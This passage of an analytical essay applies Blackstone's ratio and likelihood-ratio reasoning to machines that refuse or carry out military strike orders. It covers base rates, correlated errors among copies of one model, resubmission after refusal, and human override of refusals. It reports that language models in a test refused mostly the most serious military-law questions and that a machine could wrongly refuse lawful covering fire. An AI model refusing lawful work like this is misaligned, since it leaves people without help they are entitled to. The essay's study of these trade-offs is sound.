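| 95% | Strike | Strike |
| 85% | Refuse | Strike |
| 50% | Refuse | Strike |
| 15% | Refuse | Strike |
| 5% | Refuse | Refuse |

Blackstone's ratio can be applied only after someone has decided who the accused is. Two programmers told to "apply Blackstone" could therefore build machines that disagree about almost every doubtful order, and the ratio gives no basis for choosing between them.

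The reasons behind the maxim favour the person over the order, because Blackstone was worried about innocent people suffering, and an order cannot suffer. The best argument for favouring the order is that refusing can hurt people too, such as troops waiting for covering fire, and that a subordinate is badly placed to judge. The US Army's 1956 manual on land warfare, which appears in Famous Trials' *The Law of Land Warfare, 1956*, made allowance for soldiers who, under war discipline, could not be expected "to weigh scrupulously the legal merits" of an order, though it added that they must obey only lawful ones. That allowance makes little sense for a machine, which nobody will court-martial and which can check an order against a long list of rules in seconds.

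The arguments that superiors usually know more and that most orders are lawful are stronger. But both bear on how likely a given order is to be lawful. An engineer who includes them in the machine's estimate of that likelihood and then adds a presumption of lawfulness counts them twice.

An engineer might also mistakenly copy the standard used in war crimes trials, where the accused is the attacker. The ICTY, the United Nations court for crimes committed in the Yugoslav wars, tried Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges said that where a victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. This gives the accused the benefit of the doubt, as Blackstone wanted. A weapon following the same rule could fire whenever a reasonable person could have believed the target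 was a combatant, even though an attacker in doubt is supposed to hold fire.

### Ten thousand orders

Even after someone has decided who corresponds to the accused, the ratio does not measure how well the machine works. Suppose a machine checks 10,000 orders, catching 90 per cent of the unlawful ones and wrongly refusing 2 per cent of the lawful ones. The table shows its results in two armies, one of which gives ten times as many unlawful orders as the other.

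| | 1% of orders are unlawful | 10% of orders are unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful orders | 100 | 1,000 |
| Rightful refusals | 90 | 900 |
| Wrongful compliances | 10 | 100 |
| Wrongful refusals | 198 | 180 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 31% | 83% |
| Wrongful refusals for each wrongful compliance | 19.8 | 1.8 |

The software is identical in both columns. An inspector who wanted ten wrongful refusals for each wrongful compliance would call it far too cautious in the first army and far too ready to comply in the second. A commander in the first army would see that more than two-thirds of the refusals were mistaken and might stop taking them seriously, while a commander in the second would learn to trust them.

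Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, gives a way to separate the machine's accuracy from how often an army's orders are unlawful. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports one explanation over another. Here it is the chance that the machine objects to an unlawful order divided by the chance that it objects to a lawful one, 0.90/0.02, or 45. Multiplying the odds that an order was unlawful before the objection by 45 gives the odds after it. In the first army, the odds rise from 1:99 to 45:99, a 31 per cent probability that the order was unlawful. In the second, they rise from 1:9 to 45:9, or 83 per cent.

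The same calculation shows when the machine is worth using. If obeying an unlawful order is ten times as bad as refusing a lawful one, refusal is justified once the odds that the order is unlawful reach 1 to 10. The machine's objection raises the odds that far only if they started at 1 to 450 or higher. In an army where one order in a thousand is unlawful, the machine would refuse about 200 lawful orders for every nine unlawful ones it stopped, so someone who accepts the ten-to-one ratio should switch it off. Someone who thinks wrongful compliance is a hundred times as bad as wrongful refusal should keep it on until unlawful orders are rarer than about one in 4,500.

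Nobody knows what share of strike orders are unlawful, and the share surely changes. It would be high in an army whose government had begun to order massacres. The machine's refusals would be most useful and most often correct there, but the people in command would also have the strongest reason to remove the machine.

### What the attacker could have known

Evidence that turns up years later can show whether a defendant stole a horse, but whether an attack was lawful depends on what the attacker could reasonably have known when he made it. In 1948 American judges at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needlessly devastating Finnmark in northern Norway. He had mistakenly feared that Soviet troops were coming after him. The judges looked at conditions "as they appeared to the defendant at the time" and found that he could reasonably have thought the destruction necessary,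 as the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* recounts.

The rule on civilian harm works similarly. Attackers have to apply it before and during an attack, so the outcome is of limited use in judging them, as Boogaard (2019) explains in *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law*. A strike that kills a family may therefore be lawful. If the attackers never checked who was in a car, striking it may be unlawful even if the strike kills an enemy general.

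This separates wrongful compliance from the harm that makes it matter. A machine could obey only lawful orders and still kill many people who should have lived. After a strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, an inspector general found no violation of the law of war. The best reply is that courts have the same difficulty and cope with it. When a jury convicts an innocent man on evidence that would have convinced anybody, lawyers still call it a wrongful conviction, though nobody blames the jurors. An engineer can likewise count a dead civilian as a harm whatever the machine's sensors showed, and leave the question of what anyone could have known to those who decide on blame.

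A standard based on available knowledge also has the odd effect of giving operators more excuses when their drone has a poor camera, because it collects less information. The duty to take feasible precautions limits this, because a commander who could have sent a better drone may have to explain why he did not. The robot that Grimal and Pollard imagine would recheck its target and its estimate of civilian harm continuously until the moment of firing, which would leave few honest mistakes to excuse.

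Machines could also leave a better record. The Lieber Institute's article faults Rendulic's judges for treating his fear of the Soviets as uniform, when the threat he perceived varied by place and time. A weapon that stored its estimates minute by minute would let a court see how it had assessed the threat at each point, if the record survived.

### Deaths that the law allows

No criminal court may knowingly convict an innocent person because doing so would bring about a great deal of good, but the law of war permits attacks that will foreseeably kill civilians. Article 51 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, quoted in a ruling reproduced by Case Matrix Network, forbids such an attack if the expected civilian loss would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". So when a machine applies the law of war, an innocent person's suffering does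 not by itself show that the machine made an error.

Better sensors also could not settle whether an expected loss is "excessive". Suppose ten military lawyers study an order to bomb a command post, which will probably kill four people living above it. They agree on every fact, but seven think the loss acceptable and three think it excessive. If the machine treats this as a 70 per cent chance that the order is lawful and requires 91 per cent, it will refuse, and under that rule one lawyer in ten could block almost any contested strike. If it follows the majority, it will bomb the building although three competent lawyers think that would be a crime. Blackstone's ratio does not help here, because it was meant for doubt about what happened. The judges in the Galić case asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, and reasonable people in that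 position can differ over how much expected loss is too much.

The comparison still partly holds if a person makes the value judgements and the machine assesses the facts. Whether anyone is at home above the command post, and how many people, are factual questions, and a harm ratio can set how certain the machine must be about them. A person can decide how many deaths would be acceptable to destroy a command post before the machine is launched, in terms that others can inspect.

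The machine also has to count the residents' deaths as a harm when the strike is lawful. If an engineer penalizes only unlawful strikes, the machine will treat a lawful attack that kills four residents as no worse than one that kills nobody, and nothing in its programming will favor waiting an hour until they have gone to work. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, but penalizing every expected civilian death would make the machine look for precautions even when no rule plainly applied.

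### Prevention, and attacks already under way

A court that convicts a man blames him for something he did, but a military strike involves no such judgment. An eighteen-year-old conscript asleep in his barracks is a lawful target even if he has done nothing wrong, so "lawful target" is a poor match for "guilty". If ten such conscripts escape, it isn't clear that anything bad has happened, and Shany and Shereshevsky would say that sparing them can be the better choice.

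Ross's argument from blame therefore doesn't apply here, as it doesn't apply to quarantine. But a person wrongly chosen is still harmed, and since death is worse than prison, the lack of blame is a weak reason to let a machine kill on less evidence than a court needs to imprison.

The harm of wrongful inaction varies much more for a strike than it does in court. Stephen remarked that everything depends on what the guilty men have been doing, which for a strike means what they are about to do. In December 2025 a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, raised an extreme case with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He asked whether the company's ban on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gives two accounts of the answer. People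 familiar with the administration said that Amodei told the Pentagon to check with the company during the attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence.

Whoever is right, missile defence is an easy case because missiles carry no people. If shooting down a harmless object does one unit of harm and letting a warhead through does ten thousand, then under Kaplan's formula the system should fire at anything with more than about a 0.01 per cent chance of being a warhead. One can accept this threshold for missiles and still want a machine to be very sure before it kills a person.

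Orders to defend troops who are already under fire are much harder. Suppose six soldiers are trapped by gunfire, probably from a certain house, and a machine is ordered to shell it. If the gunfire does come from there, six soldiers die if the machine refuses. If it comes from next door, shelling kills four residents and saves nobody. When every life counts the same, the machine should fire if it is more than 40 per cent sure of the house. When killing a resident counts ten times as much as failing to save a soldier, it should fire only above 87 per cent. Between those two figures, the machine refuses because of a weight that somebody chose months earlier, and the soldiers die if the gunfire was coming from the house.

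A low overall refusal rate is therefore not very reassuring. In the multiple-choice test that Johns and colleagues gave to language models, refusals were rare but tended to come on the most serious questions, such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees. A machine that refused one lawful order in fifty would do far more damage if the refused orders were requests for covering fire than if they were orders to photograph a bridge.

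### No appeal, and often no answer

A convicted man can appeal, while an acquittal is usually final. When a machine refuses a lawful order to strike, the officer can often repeat the order, explain it or send a pilot, but a mistaken killing cannot be undone. In this respect, the case for leaning towards inaction is stronger for the machine than for the court, at least when the target will still be there in an hour.

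Courts also discover some of their mistakes, while armies may never learn of theirs. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when the enemy jams a drone's radio link, nobody can verify what it saw or aimed at, even after the strike. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia left enough wreckage for investigators to determine that it had flown without a link to any operator. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at the petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. The operators had chosen a category of target rather than a particular victim. Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that a court could convict anyone in such a case, because the law requires intent tied to a specific attack.

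Courts do not know their error rates either, and a machine's are easier to estimate. Testers can give a machine thousands of orders whose lawfulness they have settled in advance, which nobody can do with a sitting jury. But test orders are tidier than real ones, and the errors that come to light in the field are a biased sample. A commander whose lawful order was refused will complain the same day, whereas a wrongful strike may leave nobody to report it. Engineers who adjust the machine to the errors they hear about will therefore gradually make it more willing to strike.

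Forensic examiners compare bullets to judge whether they came from the same gun. *The Neglected Error* (Cuellar, 2025) reports that only 45 per cent of 28 studies of their accuracy gave both the rate of false matches and the rate of missed ones. Cuellar suspects that Blackstone's maxim is partly to blame for this focus on one kind of error, since lawyers who follow it fear false matches most. But examiners can bring either rate to zero if they ignore the other. An examiner who never declares a match will never make a false one, but will miss every true one. In the same way, a machine that never refuses an order will never refuse one wrongly, even if it obeys orders it should have refused.

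Wrongly clearing the guilty gets less attention than wrongly accusing the innocent, but the first error can cause the second. If only four guns could have fired a bullet and an examiner wrongly rules out the right one, suspicion falls on the owners of the other three. Similarly, if a drone searching for a bomber among four parked cars wrongly clears the bomber's car, the mistake could make each innocent driver look more dangerous.

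### One error in every copy

Wrongful convictions mostly happen one at a time, with different jurors, but an army may run the same software in every drone. Suppose a thousand drones each encounter an unfamiliar type of relief truck, and each has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for a rocket launcher. If the mistakes are independent, the drones will destroy about ten trucks. If the drones all run one program and see nearly the same image, there may be a 99 per cent chance that they destroy none and a 1 per cent chance that they destroy all thousand. The average is ten in both cases, so multiplying the average number of errors by a harm ratio gives both fleets the same score.

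Experiments with language models suggest how little is gained by asking more copies. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* reports one in which ten copies of a model bet against one another on yes-or-no questions. Errors by copies of the same model had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 would mean that they were unrelated and 1 that the copies always failed together. The number of independent forecasters to which *n* such copies are equivalent is

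*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation],

which for ten copies is 10/7.12, or about 1.4. As *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) also found, the ten together were right 68 per cent of the time, no better than one copy alone at 70 per cent.

Getting the second opinion from another company's model may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The correlation between their errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. Likely reasons include that the models were trained on much of the same internet text and then refined with similar methods. Some of the models may also have seen some of the answers in training, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

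*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) offers a more innocent explanation. Some questions are harder than others, and any two competent forecasters will tend to fail on the hard ones, even if neither influences the other. This matters for judging whether the models are too alike, but it matters less to an army, which most needs a second opinion on the hard orders and will not get a useful one there, whatever the cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a more telling test, measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. None of these studies tested targeting software, which uses images and signals more than text, so the correlations there could be higher or lower.

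People share errors as well. Everyone following the white Corolla in Kabul had been told to look for one. Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers who find a fault can correct it in every copy overnight, while a lesson learned by one jury stays with those twelve people. An army could get some of that benefit at less risk by running different software in different units, updating them at different times, and suspending every copy when one makes a grave mistake. Criminal courts don't need these precautions, and Blackstone's ratio does not suggest them.

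### People learn what the machine refuses

Epps argued that criminals, prosecutors and voters all respond to a standard of proof. Soldiers would respond faster to how a machine behaves, because they would deal with it every day. Kaplow distinguishes legal decisions that control future conduct, such as whether to allow a building, from decisions that give people reasons to behave well beforehand, such as whether to hold a polluter liable. A refusal does both, because it stops one strike and the officer learns from it what kind of order the machine will refuse.

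The obvious response to a refusal is to reword the order and try again. If the machine misses an unlawful order one time in ten and each attempt is independent, 41 per cent of unlawful orders will get through within five attempts. But allowing a second attempt might be sensible. In the army with 100 unlawful orders out of 10,000, it would raise wrongful compliances from 10 to 19 and cut wrongful refusals from 198 to about 4. If a wrongful compliance does ten times the harm of a wrongful refusal, total harm would fall from 298 units to 194. A third attempt would raise it to about 271. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since a program that misreads a certain kind of order may misread it every time. A log of repeated orders would at least show who keeps resubmitting them.

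Enemies will adapt too. If they learn that the machine never fires near ambulances, some will travel in ambulances, which is a war crime. The army might then lower the machine's standard for firing near ambulances, and patients will be harmed as a result. Keeping secret what triggers a refusal helps for a while. The army can do this without hiding the weights, because an enemy who knows that a dead civilian counts fifty times as much as a missed target has learned very little about how to fool the camera.

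### What can be carried over

Despite these differences, some habits from the other cases carry over to machines. The most basic is to say openly how bad each kind of error is. Philadelphia's administrators did this, which made it possible to see that the forecasts did not fit the weights they had stated. For a weapon, the people politically responsible for its use should say how bad each error is, not the engineer who sets the threshold.

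The weights have to be kept separate from the threshold and the error counts. For strikes that can wait, a defence ministry might declare that killing a protected person is fifty times as bad as letting a real target go, which gives a confidence threshold of 98 per cent. Testers might report that the machine carries out 10 per cent of unlawful orders and refuses 2 per cent of lawful ones, and inspectors might later report how many errors of each kind they found in the field. If the field results are bad, the ministry can ask whether the machine is inaccurate, its confidence figures are wrong or officers are giving more unlawful orders. If the ministry had published only "fifty to one", it could not tell which of these had happened.

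Other fields also require more certainty before doing things that nobody can undo, with a revealing exception.

| Decision | Roughly how sure the decision-maker must be | What can put a mistake right |
|---|---|---|
| Closer supervision of a probationer, at Philadelphia's stated ratio | 9% | The supervision ends |
| Prostate biopsy | 10% | The biopsy finds no cancer |
| Commitment to a mental hospital | 73% | Doctors notice and release the patient |
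| Criminal conviction | 90% | An appeal, except after an execution |
| Police shooting of a fleeing suspect | 50% | Nothing |
| Soldier carrying out an order to kill | 10% | Nothing |

The last figure assumes that a soldier must obey unless she is about 90 per cent sure that the order is unlawful. In the first four rows, more severe measures require stronger evidence, as expected. The two decisions that kill immediately do not fit this pattern, and a soldier needs no more confidence in an order to kill than a doctor needs in a suspicion of cancer. The usual excuses are urgency and discipline, but they apply to a machine only when an attack is under way. For a strike that can wait, there is no good reason to hold a machine to the soldier's standard, and it should need at least as much confidence as a criminal court.

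Armies seem to accept some sort of scale. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Michael said that the Pentagon is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. Walker Munro, in *Superior Orders*, thinks that the duty to disobey is less urgent when an order does not involve force against an enemy, and that there may then be more time to question it. These points concern how much freedom a machine has and how closely a person should examine an order, but not how sure the machine must be.

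The second check, which medicine uses to make false alarms tolerable, is also worth keeping. Walker Munro proposes that people confirm an uncrewed system's reports by observation from the ground, the air or a satellite, since these sources can fail in different ways. A machine's refusals need checking too. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that a machine should never refuse without giving reasons, and that a person should be able to overrule some kinds of refusal after proving their authority and accepting liability.

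Their scheme gives two answers for an unlawful strike. It lets a user overrule a refusal based on illegality, as when a passenger forces a robot taxi to make a forbidden U-turn on the way to hospital, but not a refusal that protects other people nearby, because those people cannot consent to the danger. An unlawful strike is both illegal and dangerous to others, though the second rule fits it much better, since the residents of a house cannot agree to the shelling. If nobody can overrule a refusal, however, a faulty sensor could get the six trapped soldiers killed. A reasonable compromise would let someone overrule the machine only if that person did not give the order, has seen the machine's reasons and will answer for the result. Under fire there may be no time for this, and the machine would have to rely on the weights chosen in advance.

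### Does a number license error?

The main reason to write down and publish the weights is that any threshold already implies them, and people outside the project can't object to weights they haven't seen. Published weights would also let people check whether two units treat the same kind of order alike, a consistency that courts have failed to achieve with the words "reasonable doubt".

On the other hand, an officer who reads that one wrong target in eleven is tolerable may treat the number as permission and stop worrying about the eleventh. According to the Israeli officers, the army approved Lavender knowing that about one name in ten was wrong. A number can also make a confidence score seem precise when no one has checked it against actual outcomes. Others can reuse the number for a harsher purpose, as Philadelphia's judges hoped to do with bail. Tribe's objection to announcing sacrifices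 in advance also applies to weapons.

Vague words have not prevented any of this. The crews in Kabul had no percentage, and "reasonable certainty" permits mistakes without specifying how many. Still, the objection is strong against a number that works as an allowance. If an army permits a squadron five wrongful strikes a year and it has made two by December, someone will notice that there are three left. A weight leaves no unused strikes, because if killing a protected person counts as fifty, it counts as fifty the first time and the sixth.

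It is better to set an acceptable number of errors only for the milder kind. Engineers can reasonably decide how many needless pull-ups a fighter pilot will tolerate, or how many lawful orders a machine may refuse before commanders switch it off. Each case of wrongful compliance needs an investigation, even when the total is no higher than the tests predicted. A threshold of 98 per cent still accepts that up to one in fifty of the cases that only just meet it will be a mistake. A minister who is unwilling to approve that can raise the threshold or decide that the machine should not be given such orders.
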